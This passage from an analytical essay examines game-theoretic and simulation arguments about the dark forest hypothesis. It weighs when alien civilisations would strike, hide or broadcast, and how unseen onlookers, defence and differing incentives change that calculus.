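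| Civilisations that could strike | Chance that each launches | Chance that someone launches |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 96% |
| 10 | 16% | 83% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 80% |

A crowd of potential attackers is therefore slightly less dangerous than a pair, because each one relies on the others to attack. If they acted independently, as in the earlier example with ten attackers, the danger would grow with their number. In both cases, a target is in serious danger if many civilisations want to destroy it and could do so with little effort.

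The model assumes that they do want to destroy it, since nobody would launch if *V* were less than *K*. Navarro and Pereau's result that hiding is dominant depends on a similar premise. In some of their games, a civilisation outside the game immediately destroys anyone whose position becomes known. Hiding is sensible in that situation, but this does not show that fear would turn peaceful civilisations into attackers.

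Vidal and colleagues make a much stronger claim in their review of technosignatures. They write that if the possibility of annihilation outweighs any benefit from curiosity or collaboration, the Nash equilibrium is to stay silent and immediately attack the source of any detected signal. That assumption is not enough, because in changkun's game restraint is still an equilibrium when π is 0.1 and *q* is 0.7, however bad annihilation is. Immediate attack is the only equilibrium when π exceeds the threshold, so the claim holds only if many civilisations are hostile or weapons are very reliable.

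### If defence beats attack

Nobody knows how often an interstellar strike would succeed. Smith thinks that the most advanced civilisations could kill anyone they could see. According to Kuusela and Roy, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis argue that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could easily make very destructive weapons. Janne Korhonen argued in 2013 that uncertainty would deter attackers. As Kuusela and Roy summarise the argument, the target might become stronger than the attacker before the attack arrived, or survivors might seek revenge.

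Survivors matter a great deal because *q* is the chance of destroying a civilisation completely. Suppose each civilisation has eight settlements, and an attacker has an independent 90% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all eight is only 43%. With π at 0.1, that is just below the 45% at which striking becomes risk-dominant, so even a very good weapon may not make a first strike the safer choice against a civilisation that has spread out.

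If better defence lowers *q* to 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.7 and the tipping share to 67%, which makes restraint much more stable. But two civilisations that were each certain the other would attack would still do better to strike first, unless *K* were more than *q*²*M*, or 9% of the loss from extinction.

If the two sides are unequal, the stronger has less to fear from retaliation. Let *q* be the chance that its strike succeeds and *s* the chance that the weaker side's does. The same derivation gives the stronger side a threshold of 1 − *q* + *K*/(*sM*). With *q* at 0.99, *s* at 0.01 and *K* at 0.0005*M*, the threshold is only 0.06. But a neighbour that weak is hardly a threat, so striking it is worthwhile only if *K* is very small compared with *M*. If *K* is 0.05*M*, the threshold is 5.01, and since *r* can never exceed 1, the stronger side should never strike.

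changkun's second simulation shows the same pattern. Its civilisations grow, occasionally leap ahead, and decide by formulas like these. At the lower cost, peaceful civilisations struck 68% of those they found that were at least five times smaller, 1% of their equals and nobody larger. Removing all the hostile civilisations made almost no difference. At the higher cost, the share of all finds that ended in a peaceful civilisation's strike fell from 36% to 1%. So strong civilisations may well kill off young ones without anyone being hostile by nature, provided that killing them costs next to nothing. It would not cost next to nothing if the civilisation had even modest moral objections to extermination, of the kind that Kuusela and Roy include.

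### Proving goodwill

Irreversible disarmament could prove goodwill, and once two civilisations have located each other, neither has to come out of hiding to do it.

Disarming can make a civilisation safer even if its neighbour stays armed. Suppose π is 0.1, *q* is 0.7, and two civilisations expect each other to strike. Striking first leaves either one with a 21% risk of extinction. If one visibly and permanently gave up its weapons, a peaceful neighbour would have no reason to attack it. Only a hostile neighbour would, so the risk would be 0.1 × 0.7, or 7%. Disarming is safer than striking first whenever π is below 1 − *q*, which is also when restraint is an equilibrium if strikes use few resources. If π were 0.35 instead of 0.1, striking first would be safer.

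Disarming can reassure a neighbour only if the neighbour sees it before launching an attack, and at a distance of 50 light-years the light takes 50 years to arrive. The neighbour must also believe that the civilisation has no hidden weapons and will not build new ones. If technology can advance suddenly, the promise not to build new weapons is the hardest to guarantee, because a civilisation that has destroyed its weapons can't easily destroy its ability to invent more. changkun suggests gifts of resources or technology as other costly signals, though a gift of technology might improve the recipient's weapons.

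If peaceful civilisations send such signals and hostile ones do not, a civilisation that stays quiet after being located reveals that it is hostile. If both kinds send them, receiving a signal does not show whether the sender is peaceful.

### Who does the attacking?

Smith asks who would do the exterminating if everyone were hiding. He is objecting to Liu's claim that every civilisation should become genocidal, not to the idea that civilisations might hide from a few genocidal ones. He also points out that the most powerful civilisations could inspect every star and destroy whatever they found, and humanity's survival suggests that they don't. That is some evidence, although if they had destroyed humanity, we would not be here to observe it.

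One reply is that a threat can deter without being carried out. If everyone hides well, nobody is found and nobody attacks, but each may still have good reason to hide, because it might be attacked if found. For the threat to be credible, striking must be a civilisation's best choice once it has found someone. In changkun's game it can be, even if no civilisation is hostile by nature. With π at zero and *q* at 0.7, mutual striking is still an equilibrium, because a civilisation that expects an attack does best to strike first. A galaxy of entirely peaceful civilisations could therefore stay silent for ever because each believes the others would attack, and nothing would happen to prove them wrong.

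The same civilisations could instead believe that the others would not attack. Restraint is also an equilibrium, and if everyone expected it, being found would be harmless and there would be no reason to hide. The payoffs alone allow both outcomes, so the belief that others would attack needs some other basis. In Liu's novel, the basis is evidence from Luo Ji's earlier test, in which somebody destroyed the star. That evidence makes his threat to reveal the invaders' position credible enough to stop an invasion.

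In changkun's second simulation, civilisations also fall silent because of what they observe. Each one starts out believing that a civilisation that has been found has only a 0.5% chance of being destroyed, and revises this figure based on what it sees. Among those that survived for at least 100 steps, the ones in hiding had seen strikes and typically put the chance at 13%, while the ones still broadcasting had kept to 0.5%. When changkun prevented civilisations from learning, they all broadcast. With the detection chances from the earlier example, a civilisation that believed the 0.5% figure would hide only if extinction were more than about 2,200 times as bad as losing the benefit of contact and making the effort to hide. One that believed the 13% figure would hide if extinction were more than about 85 times as bad.

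This kind of silence lasts only if strikes keep destroying newcomers. Newcomers in the simulation began by broadcasting, and typically only 13% survived for 100 steps. If the strikes stopped, later newcomers would see no reason to hide. They might hide anyway if they started out more afraid, but changkun chose the 0.5% figure, and nobody knows what a real civilisation would believe before it had seen anything. Humanity has never observed an interstellar strike, so its fear of one comes from arguments like these and from fiction.

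## How civilisations nobody has detected change the case for attack

A successful first strike ends the danger in a game between two civilisations that have located each other. If the galaxy has other inhabitants, the strike may create a new danger, because a civilisation the attacker has never detected may see it and respond.

A small addition to changkun's game shows roughly how much this could matter. Suppose again that 70% of strikes succeed, so the striker has a 21% risk of dying in its target's retaliation. Suppose also that each undetected onlooker independently has a 5% chance of seeing the strike and destroying the striker.

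| Undetected onlookers | Risk of extinction from striking | How likely an attack must be before striking is safer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 30% |
| 2 | 29% | 41% |
| 5 | 39% | 56% |
| 10 | 53% | 75% |
| 19 | 70% | Striking is never safer |

If a tenth of civilisations strike regardless, five onlookers are enough to make waiting the risk-dominant choice. With 19 onlookers, waiting is safer even for a civilisation that is certain its neighbour will attack. The 5% figure is invented, but changkun proves that the striker's payoff falls with every additional third party that might see the strike. An attacker can't tell which row of the table applies to it.

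### Korhonen and Yu on unseen witnesses

Korhonen's *MAD with aliens?* (2013) made this argument first, using the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. In Dam's account of Korhonen's formula, an attacker escapes punishment only if four conditions are met. It must identify its target, hit it and destroy it, and no other civilisation must be able to reply. An attacker that is 95% sure of each condition has about an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of escaping, which leaves a 19% risk of punishment. To cut that risk to 1%, it would have to be about 99.75% sure of each.

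Better telescopes and weapons can improve the first three probabilities, but they help much less with the fourth, because a civilisation that has detected nobody else may have missed others that exist. Korhonen adds that colonies founded by either side could warn others even if the attack succeeded. The formula somewhat overstates the danger because it counts every failure as punished, even a missed shot that nobody notices.

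Korhonen concludes that sending messages is relatively safe, but advises caution about interstellar missions, because the ability to travel between stars might look like a threat. According to Dam, part of the reasoning is that a neighbour close to our level would fear our retaliation, while one far ahead could find us anyway. Fear of retaliation doesn't protect humanity, which has no interstellar weapons. Another of Korhonen's reasons applies even to unarmed senders, because a paranoid listener has to consider that a message may be bait, sent to lure out hostile civilisations and destroy them. If one message in twenty were bait, attacking the source would carry up to a 5% risk of extinction. That risk is a useful deterrent if somebody is willing to lay bait, or if attackers merely believe that somebody might. Nautilus's account of Korhonen's work adds the possibility that neighbouring civilisations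 would see the attack and join the battle.

Yu argued in 2015 that Liu's rule needed revising for a similar reason. In the passages Dam quotes, Yu writes that a hunter who shoots a child takes a greater risk than one who leaves it alone, because more powerful hunters may come looking for the shooter. Yu therefore advises a civilisation that discovers another to reduce contact with the outside, and neither watch nor eliminate the other civilisation.

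Korhonen and Yu agree about striking but give nearly opposite advice about being seen. Korhonen argues that undetected onlookers protect a civilisation that has done nothing, because they make others afraid to attack it, whereas Yu sees them as a danger to anyone who attracts their attention.

### What one neighbour implies about the rest

Jebari and Asker argue that finding a nearby civilisation would be evidence of many others that we had not found. Suppose the galaxy is either crowded or nearly empty, and we think the two equally likely. If the chance of a civilisation close enough for us to find is 10% in a crowded galaxy and 0.01% in a nearly empty one, a discovery would make us 99.9% sure that the galaxy is crowded.

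Jebari and Asker then ask how humanity and its neighbour could both have survived among so many civilisations. If civilisations attacked those they found, one or both would probably be gone already, so some mechanism must be preventing attacks. They conclude that the two sides would avoid the Hobbesian trap if each assumed that the other was unlikely to attack. The undetected civilisations take no part in the game, which, as Dam points out, still has only two players. But their existence gives both sides a reason to expect restraint, which makes restraint a focal point. In changkun's game with no undetected civilisations, both sides would need to put the chance of an attack below 30%.

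The mechanism matters more than this argument implies. If it is fear of witnesses, strong defences or a general dislike of killing, it would still protect us after a discovery. But it might be concealment. Civilisations that hide well don't attack each other because they don't find each other, and a discovery would mean that this protection had failed.

Concealment can also undermine the first step. Suppose a crowded galaxy holds 10,000 civilisations, of which only one is visible, while a sparse galaxy holds ten that make no effort to hide. There is about one civilisation to find in the crowded galaxy and ten in the sparse one, so a discovery would suggest that the galaxy was sparse. In general, according to an early version of Dam's paper, a discovery raises the expected advantage of waiting if discoveries are more likely in galaxies where waiting was already safer, and lowers it if civilisations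 are easiest to find in the most dangerous galaxies. (Having identified a particular target may add another reason to attack.) Jebari and Asker's inference is therefore weakest in a galaxy where most civilisations are silent.

### If a strike is easier to see than a hider

The same early version argues against the dark forest hypothesis while accepting its assumptions. changkun cites it for the claim that universal hiding can be an equilibrium even when universal striking is not. The claim holds if a civilisation the attacker has not detected is more likely to notice a strike than anyone is to find a civilisation in hiding.

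Suppose there are seven civilisations, each of which destroys any other it locates. One of them has located one neighbour and knows nothing of the other five. If it stays hidden, each of the six has a 3% chance of finding it, so its chance of survival is 0.97⁶, or 83%. If it strikes, it is certain to remove the neighbour, but each of the other five has a 20% chance of seeing the strike, in addition to the 3% chance of finding it anyway. Its chance of survival falls to (0.8 × 0.97)⁵, or 28%. Striking would improve its chance of survival only if each of the other five had less than about a 0.6% chance of seeing the strike.

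A more aggressive galaxy doesn't change the comparison much, because a striker is in more danger from those that see it and a hider is in more danger from those that find it. To a first approximation, striking is safer if the neighbour's chance of finding and attacking the civilisation exceeds the expected number of others that would see the strike and act on it. The chain of suspicion works against the attacker, because civilisations that must fear anyone who might be hostile have even more reason to fear one they have seen strike.

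The result depends on the civilisation still being hidden from its neighbour. If the neighbour had an 80% chance of finding it instead of 3%, the civilisation would have only a 17% chance of surviving by hiding, so striking would be better, with its chance of survival still at 28%. The argument for hiding is therefore weak when the two have already located each other.

The theorem also concerns only the choice between hiding and striking. If no civilisation strikes, broadcasting is safe and there is no need to hide. The theorem therefore supports not attacking, but whether it also supports silence depends on which civilisations still attack.

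### When the list of neighbours may be incomplete

The current version of Dam's paper is more general and takes no side. Dam examines sixteen treatments of the decision to strike, ten of which assume that all the players are known. The other six include unseen civilisations only in games with instant replies, in simulations, or in arguments without a model. But no civilisation can know that it has found all its neighbours, so Dam asks how far it can trust advice based only on the neighbour it has located.

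The main example is a civilisation that knows its neighbour will attack it. Time passes in steps, and the civilisation has a 90% chance of getting through each one if nobody attacks. The neighbour attacks in every step after the first, and each attack has a 99% chance of succeeding. Striking now has a 90% chance of destroying the neighbour. Counting the present step and the two that follow, the civilisation can expect to be there for this many steps:

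- if it does nothing: 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 1.91
- if it strikes: 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.901 = 2.63

The 0.901 is the 90% chance that the strike works, plus the small chance that it fails and the civilisation survives the neighbour's attack. If nobody else exists, striking is better by 0.72 steps.

Let *w* be the probability that an unseen civilisation does something that matters to the civilisation deciding whether to strike, by attacking it, helping it or striking its neighbour. In the worst case for striking, somebody destroys the deciding civilisation soon after it strikes, but would have protected it completely if it had held back. Striking then loses it up to 0.9 steps. So striking has the higher average whatever else the civilisation believes only if 0.72(1 − *w*) is greater than 0.9*w*, that is, if *w* is below about 0.445.

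No other example would raise this threshold to one half. Any course that the civilisation doesn't expect to destroy it gives it more than 1.9 steps, and no course can give it more than 2.8. One course's lead over another is therefore always smaller than the lead an unseen civilisation could reverse. This also applies to doing nothing and to collaborating, and over any number of later steps. The only exception is a civilisation that knows every course except one would destroy it.

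The threshold for striking the known aggressor depends on how far ahead the civilisation looks and on whether unseen civilisations might help:

| Later steps | If unseen civilisations may attack or help | If they can only attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

The threshold of 0.039 is so low because it assumes very generous help. The civilisation has a 10% risk of dying from ordinary causes in each step, so it can't expect to last much more than ten steps however well the strike goes. Over two hundred steps, striking is better by about 7.3, while an unseen protector that removed every ordinary danger for the whole period could add 179. If help could raise the chance of surviving each step to only 95%, Dam's formula would give a threshold of about 0.30.

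The threshold also rises with the distance to the nearest unseen neighbour, because nobody can reply to a strike before its light reaches them. Over six later steps, the threshold is 0.398 if a reply could arrive in the first, 0.525 if none could arrive before the third, and 0.768 if none could arrive before the fifth. A civilisation that knew its nearest unseen neighbour was far away could therefore rely much more on what it knew about the neighbour it had located. But it can't know this, because an unseen neighbour may be just as close as the located one.

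### Why this recommends no course

Putting *w* above the threshold does not by itself give a civilisation a reason to hold its fire. It means only that some beliefs about the onlookers would make striking the worse choice. If the civilisation thought the onlookers would behave the same way whatever it did, it should still strike the known aggressor, even if it were 90% sure that the onlookers would attack.

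Restraint and collaboration also have thresholds. Suppose the neighbour would return any collaboration, and that this would remove the ordinary dangers of each later step. If unseen civilisations never help, the threshold for collaborating rather than doing nothing rises with the period considered, from 0.10 for two later steps to 0.59 for twenty and 0.85 for sixty. Collaboration can therefore be very safe, but only over long periods and if unseen civilisations never help. If some might help, the threshold for collaborating also stays below one half.

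One might think that a strike could at least never improve how the onlookers behave. Dam constructs a case in which it does. A strong unseen civilisation has already located the one that is deciding, and has a single attack, with a 99% chance of success, to use on it or on somebody else. A weak one will locate it only if it strikes, and will then attack it with a 10% chance of success. (Others are about to destroy the known neighbour in any case, so the strike gains nothing by removing it.)

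If the civilisation strikes, it draws a feeble attack from the weak attacker. The strong attacker reasons that the weak one may destroy the civilisation first, so its own expected gain from attacking falls from 0.89 of the civilisation's strength to 0.80. If it could gain 0.85 elsewhere, it leaves the civilisation alone. Because this spares the civilisation a deadly attack, it can expect to survive about 4.87 of six later steps if it strikes, compared with 1.97 if it does nothing.

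The case is contrived, since the gain elsewhere has to fall within a narrow range, but it still refutes the claim that onlookers can only make a strike more dangerous. Hindsight would not always settle the matter, because a civilisation sees how others responded to what it did but not how they would have responded to something else. On this analysis, Korhonen and Yu are judging what onlookers are probably like. Their judgement may well be sensible, but a civilisation can't derive it from what it knows about its neighbour.

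### Onlookers in two simulated galaxies

Simulations can at least show what follows from particular assumptions about onlookers. changkun ran the two models from the earlier sections twelve times for each setting, with 3,000 steps per run.

In the selection model, new civilisations inherit their habits of broadcasting and striking from survivors, with a 2% chance of mutation. Light and weapons take time to travel, and any strike may expose the attacker to everyone else. Peaceful contacts make a survivor more likely to leave offspring.

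At the default settings, broadcasting fell from 70% of civilisations to at most 5% in every run, even though civilisations benefited from contact. Onlookers partly explain this, and also why peaceful civilisations stopped striking. The galaxy has about ten hostile civilisations, and a broadcast reveals the sender's location to them. A strike can also reveal the attacker's location. In the setting where striking lasted, onlookers could not see it, and between 15% and 85% of peaceful civilisations were strikers at the end of eleven of the twelve runs. The share never settled, and it varied between 17% and 79% in runs of 30,000 steps.

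In the reasoning model, where civilisations grow and calculate when to hide or strike, the peaceful ones mostly struck much weaker neighbours. The table below gives the median share of their strikes that hit such neighbours in each setting.

| Setting | Share of finds that a peaceful civilisation struck |
|---|---|
| Default | 36% |
| No hostile civilisations | 37% |
| No sudden leaps in strength | 18% |
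| A 60% chance that a strike exposes its author | 14% |
| Civilisations never revise their beliefs | 14% |
| Striking costs 100 times as much | 1% |
| No growth, so all are equally strong | 0% |

Making strikes visible to other civilisations cut the killing by more than half but did not end it. A strong civilisation that strikes a weak one exposes itself mainly to others weaker than itself, which it has less reason to fear. Making strikes use more resources reduced the killing far more. In this model, then, the risk of being seen deters attacks between equals more than attacks on weak civilisations, which would include any new arrival.

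Onlookers can also make a galaxy more violent. In an agent-based model by Tan, which Dam describes, civilisations enter and leave a bounded galaxy, and those near an attack become more hostile after seeing it. When deciding whether to attack, a civilisation considers only retaliation by its target. Tan concludes that a dark forest is a phase that arises under some conditions, not a universal equilibrium. The rule that witnesses become more hostile is an assumption, as is the exposure rule in changkun's models, so neither is evidence of how real witnesses would react. Their reaction matters because witnesses that punish aggressors discourage further attacks, while witnesses that only become more nervous may launch them.

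### Silence when strikes are rare

Onlookers therefore tend to weaken the case for striking, but they also strengthen the case for hiding because they are additional potential enemies. The two effects conflict, because civilisations have little reason to hide if nobody dares to strike.

Which effect is larger depends on how much the onlookers deter one another. Suppose a broadcast reveals a civilisation to one other, which has a 7% chance of destroying it. If the broadcast reveals it to ten, and the presence of other onlookers reduces each one's chance to 0.7%, the total danger is still about 7%. If each chance falls only to 3.5%, the total rises to 30%, and if each falls to 0.1%, the total drops to 1%. So having more onlookers makes broadcasting safer only if each one's chance of destroying the broadcaster falls by a larger factor than their number grows.

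Civilisations can stay silent even when the number of strikes falls sharply, as the last row of the table illustrates. In those runs, no peaceful civilisation struck first, and 87% of newcomers survived their first 100 steps, compared with 13% by default. The galaxy held about 160 civilisations at a time instead of about 20, but only 1% of the established ones were broadcasting. The rest presumably stayed silent because the few hostile civilisations kept striking and others saw them do it.

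A few strikes can be enough to maintain this. In the reasoning model, a newcomer starts with beliefs equivalent to having watched about 20 civilisations after their discovery and seen a tenth of one destroyed. The earlier examples put the chance of detection at 0.10 for a broadcaster and 0.01 for a hider. With those chances, if extinction is 1,000 times as bad as losing the benefit of contact and making the effort to hide together, a civilisation should hide when it thinks that discovery leads to destruction more than about 1.1% of the time. Seeing one strike among its first 78 finds would be enough to convince it. In the long run, one strike for every 90 finds would keep it hidden, or one for every 900 if extinction were 10,000 times as bad.

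Strikes may also be rare only because everybody hides and attackers have no targets. The threat then remains, and a civilisation should keep hiding. If strikes are rare because attackers hold back, broadcasters will regularly come to no harm, and civilisations that learn of this will begin to broadcast. A civilisation that had never seen anybody broadcast could not tell which explanation was right, because the galaxy would look equally peaceful in both cases.

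Onlookers could therefore end the silence only by deterring hostile civilisations as well as frightened ones. Broadcasting might then last, as it could in changkun's runs without hostile civilisations. Onlookers might deter a hostile civilisation that wants to survive, but they would not deter one that attacks regardless, as changkun's hostile civilisations do.

The early version of Dam's paper also argues that broadcasting can protect the sender. A civilisation that transmits has proved it can send a warning, so a hostile listener has to count it as one more witness to any attack. Trying to silence it first is dangerous, because a failed attempt leaves it alive and able to warn others. Suppose such a warning would give the attacker a 10% chance of being destroyed, and removing the sender would reduce the attacker's other risks by the equivalent of a 1% chance of destruction. The attempt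 is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%.

This requires that the sender can see attacks on others, that the attacker fears somebody within range of the sender's warning, and that the attacker cannot be almost certain of destroying the sender. Dam argues that the last condition usually holds between stars, because a signal reveals only where a transmitter was when the signal left, and the sender's forces may be somewhere else. That may be so for a civilisation spread over many systems, but humanity's transmitters are on the same planet as nearly everything else it has.

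## Whether all civilisations would face the same incentives

If some civilisations would transmit anyway, it matters less whether attackers are common or whether onlookers deter them. An explanation for a completely silent sky has to apply to nearly every civilisation in the galaxy, and critics doubt that any single reason could.

### One exception is enough

Suppose the galaxy contains 1,000 civilisations that decide independently, and each has a 1% chance of broadcasting. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004. That chance rises to 50% only if each civilisation's chance of broadcasting falls to about 0.07%.

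The requirement is stricter if several groups within a civilisation could transmit. In National Geographic, the astrophysicist Moiya McTier notes that even cultures on Earth don't all behave alike, and expects many civilisations to contain groups that act independently, some aggressive and others curious. If each of the 1,000 civilisations has ten groups with their own transmitters, each group's chance of broadcasting must be about 0.007%. If every group also reconsiders once a century for 10,000 years, they make a million decisions in total, and the chance that each decision leads to a broadcast must be below one in a million.

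These figures hold only if the decisions are independent. Suppose instead that they all depend on how dangerous the galaxy is. Each civilisation has a 1% chance of broadcasting in a safe galaxy and a 0.001% chance in a dangerous one, and the two kinds of galaxy are equally likely. The chance of total silence is then almost 50%, because all 1,000 civilisations stay silent 99% of the time in a dangerous galaxy and almost never in a safe one. A shared reason to stay silent can therefore make total silence much more likely than it would be if each civilisation decided independently.

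### The monocultural fallacy

Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, coined the term "monocultural fallacy" for applying an explanation that could suit one culture of one species to every culture of every species throughout the galaxy's history. They were building on a 1975 argument by Michael Hart, who granted that the inhabitants of a planet of Vega might have had no interest in visiting Earth in 600,000 BC, but noted that they could have changed their minds by 599,000 BC. Even if they never did, that would not explain why nobody came from Procyon, Sirius or Altair.

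One could reply that there have been only a few civilisations, so the explanation has to hold only a few times. Wright and colleagues answer that this amounts to saying that intelligent life is rare, which was Hart's conclusion. If ten civilisations each had a 1% chance of broadcasting, the chance of total silence would be about 90%, but mainly because there are only ten.

Brin had stated a similar principle in 1983, called non-exclusiveness, which holds that diversity will prevail unless some mechanism enforces conformity. This leaves more room for the equilibrium explanation, because shared incentives could be such a mechanism. Civilisations with nothing else in common would make the same choice if it were the best one for each of them.

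Hart and Wright's group were also discussing space travel, where exceptions matter more. A single civilisation that spreads through the galaxy can leave traces everywhere, while a single broadcaster is detectable from Earth only while its signal is passing. A quiet sky therefore allows for more exceptions than an unsettled galaxy does.

In *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, Crawford (2026) discusses the zoo hypothesis, John Ball's 1973 proposal that other civilisations are deliberately hiding from us. Crawford thinks this is the most plausible way to reconcile a crowded galaxy with the lack of evidence for other civilisations, but sees no reason why many civilisations would all keep to the same rules, and concludes that technological civilisations are probably rare.

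### What could differ

The incentives in the earlier models depend on at least seven things that could vary between civilisations.

| What differs | Who might broadcast | Does it break the argument from fear? | Does it break the argument from cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value placed on survival | Those with little to lose | Yes | Only if they want others to remember them |
| Attitude to risk | Those willing to gamble | Yes | Yes, if a reply is possible |
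| Time horizon | The impatient or the patient | Yes, for the impatient | Yes, for the patient |
| Strength | Those that are hard to destroy | Yes | Only if strength also brings wealth |
| Cost of sending | Those with cheap transmitters | No | Yes, if they gain anything by sending |
| Beliefs about hostility | Those that trust strangers | Yes | No |
| Internal control | Those whose members can transmit without permission | Yes | Yes |

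In the earlier example, broadcasting raised the chance of extinction by 0.63 percentage points, so a civilisation would hide if it considered extinction 1,000 times as bad as hiding and forgoing contact. If it already had a 90% chance of dying out from other causes, broadcasting would add only 0.063 percentage points, because an attack would change the outcome only in the 10% of cases where it would otherwise survive. The civilisation should then broadcast. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, argues for caution but allows a possible exception for species in a truly desperate situation. A dying civilisation may also want to leave a record of itself, which would give it a reason to build a transmitter even if nobody replied.

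Civilisations that agree on all the facts can still make different choices if their attitudes to risk differ. Suppose broadcasting brings a 1% chance of doubling a civilisation's resources along with the 0.63% chance of extinction. A civilisation whose well-being is proportional to its resources should broadcast. One whose well-being is the square root of its resources should not, because doubling its resources would make it only 41% better off. Willingness to gamble also weakens the argument that broadcasting uses too many resources, since that argument relies on the sender being certain to use them but not certain to get a reply.

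Impatience makes a reply less valuable, but it also makes a distant attack less worrying. Suppose sending a message uses resources worth 1 unit and brings a 2% chance of a reply worth 100 units when it arrives 200 years later. A civilisation that discounts the future by 0.1% a year values the chance of a reply at about 1.6 units and sends the message. One that discounts by 1% a year values it at about 0.3 and does not. But an attack from the same distance would also come at least 200 years after the message, so an impatient civilisation that enjoys sending messages might not care about the danger.

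A civilisation's strength mostly affects the argument from fear. If an attack has an independent 95% chance of destroying each of a civilisation's 100 settlements, it has only a 0.6% chance of destroying them all. With a tenth of civilisations attacking, as before, hiding is worthwhile only if extinction is about 18,800 times as bad as forgoing contact and making the effort to hide, compared with 159 times in the original example. Kent replies that a typical species should expect others to be stronger. That is sensible advice for most, but the strongest species may have learned from long observation that it has little to fear.

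A beacon like the one Benford and colleagues designed would cost $4.1 billion, or about 0.004% of the world's annual output today. For an economy a million times larger, that expense would be as small as $4,100 is for ours. A civilisation that rich would still need a reason to broadcast, but a very weak wish to be heard would be enough.

Civilisations may also disagree about how hostile the others are. Borisenko argues that a civilisation can't survive for long without neighbours who help to defend it, so cooperation spreads like a successful gene and hostility becomes "a rare statistical anomaly". The argument is weak because an alliance that protects its members may still attack outsiders, but incentives would differ if even one civilisation believed it. A civilisation that put the share of attackers at one in 10,000 would hide only if extinction were about 159,000 times as bad as the alternative.

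Weak internal control undermines both arguments. If 50 groups have transmitters and each has a 1% chance of using one, the chance that at least one group transmits is 39%. A government could ban transmissions, but the ban would have to last as long as the civilisation did.

### Different aims, the same fear

Defenders of the argument from fear can reply that it only requires civilisations to value survival, which they need in order to pursue their other aims. Kent adds that any species in control of significant resources has probably kept a powerful urge to live and to multiply. If destruction is bad enough for all of them, hiding can be the dominant strategy even for civilisations that share no other values. This reply doesn't support the argument from cost, which requires civilisations to care little about being heard.

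Nearly every civilisation's fear must also be strong enough to keep it silent. Suppose a typical civilisation would accept at most a 0.01% extra risk of extinction in return for the benefits of broadcasting, and the others' limits form a bell curve around that figure on a logarithmic scale. Broadcasting adds 0.63%, or 63 times the typical limit. For no more than 0.07% of civilisations to accept that risk, about two-thirds must have limits within a factor of 3.7 of the typical one. If the typical limit were 0.001%, the factor would be 7.5. Nobody knows how much real civilisations vary, but these ranges are narrow for minds that evolved separately.

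Civilisations might also reach similar conclusions because they have similar evidence. If the galaxy they share is silent, they all observe that silence. Kent asks whether we can dismiss the danger of aliens who receive our messages when they seem to have made no attempt to advertise themselves, and every other civilisation could ask the same question.

However, the evidence is so thin that each civilisation's answer would depend largely on its prior assumptions. Kent and Borisenko both reason from evolution, but Kent suggests that it may favour inconspicuous species, while Borisenko suggests that it favours cooperative ones. People on Earth have had the same evidence and still disagree about METI, and a few have transmitted messages.

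### Selection without agreement

In Kent's main proposal, silence can result from selection, without civilisations agreeing on it or even thinking about it. Inhabited planets are far apart and hard to find unless their inhabitants advertise themselves. If an inhabited planet is a valuable resource, predators will take the conspicuous ones, and the survivors will be those that nobody noticed. Some survivors may have hidden on purpose, while others simply lacked the intelligence or interest to announce themselves. Kent contrasts this with Beatriz Gato-Rivera's Undetectability Conjecture, in which all advanced civilisations choose to be inconspicuous.

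Onlookers complicate this, as they complicate any first strike, because they can see a planet go quiet. If fear of onlookers deters every predator, loud species survive. Kent therefore imagines a mixture in which some species attack anything they notice, some watch for attackers and attack those, and some stay hidden. Even a species that prefers to hide may silence a noisy neighbour to avoid drawing predators to the area. Kent claims only that selection has "very significantly suppressed" conspicuous life, which leaves room for exceptions. Robin Hanson objected in *On Berserkers*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that Kent never showed any particular version of this scenario to be coherent. changkun's simulations have since provided a worked example.

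Selection is also less effective at producing quiet civilisations than quiet animals. Quiet animals tend to have quiet offspring, but a new civilisation presumably evolves on its own planet, from ancestors that never had to hide from anyone in space. Destroying loud civilisations therefore doesn't make new ones quieter, unless they descend from the survivors or learn from what happened. Without such inheritance or learning, the sky is quiet only if loud civilisations appear rarely or disappear quickly.

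### How quickly the loud would have to disappear

*Area Coverage of Expanding E.T. Signals in the Galaxy* (Grimaldi, Marcy and colleagues, 2018) provides a way to calculate the average number of signals passing Earth at a given time. A civilisation that broadcasts in every direction for 200 years fills an expanding shell 200 light-years thick, which takes 200 years to pass Earth. If broadcasters appear at a steady rate, this average is that rate multiplied by how long each one broadcasts. Their distance affects only when the signals arrive.

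If they also appear independently of one another, the chance that at least one signal is passing is 1 − e^(−*m*), where *m* is the average number of signals passing at any one time.

| New broadcasters | How long each lasts | Average number of signals passing Earth | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 years | 200 years | 0.2 | 18% |
| One per 100 years | 200 years | 2 | 86% |
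| One per 10 years | 200 years | 20 | Almost certain |
| One per 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 10 | Almost certain |

Destroying the sender does not stop a signal already on its way. According to *Demography of galactic technosignatures* (2020), the number of signals crossing the galaxy at any time is roughly the number that start each year multiplied by 100,000, even if each signal is brief. If one new broadcaster appears every 1,000 years, about 100 signals are in transit, nearly all from senders that have already stopped transmitting.

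Selection against broadcasters can still greatly reduce the uniformity needed for a silent sky. Suppose a civilisation arises every ten years and lasts 10,000 years, so that 1,000 exist at a time. If broadcasters survived as long as everyone else, the sky would have an even chance of being silent if about 0.07% of civilisations broadcast. If attackers silenced each broadcaster after 200 years, that share could be 3.5%.

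But for every broadcaster to be hit within 200 years, there would have to be a hunter within 100 light-years of each one, because a more distant hunter could not hear the broadcast and hit its source in time. The galaxy's disc has a radius of about 50,000 light-years, so covering it would take at least 250,000 hunters. If the nearest hunter were 5,000 light-years away, a broadcaster would last for at least 10,000 years, and selection would make no difference in this example.

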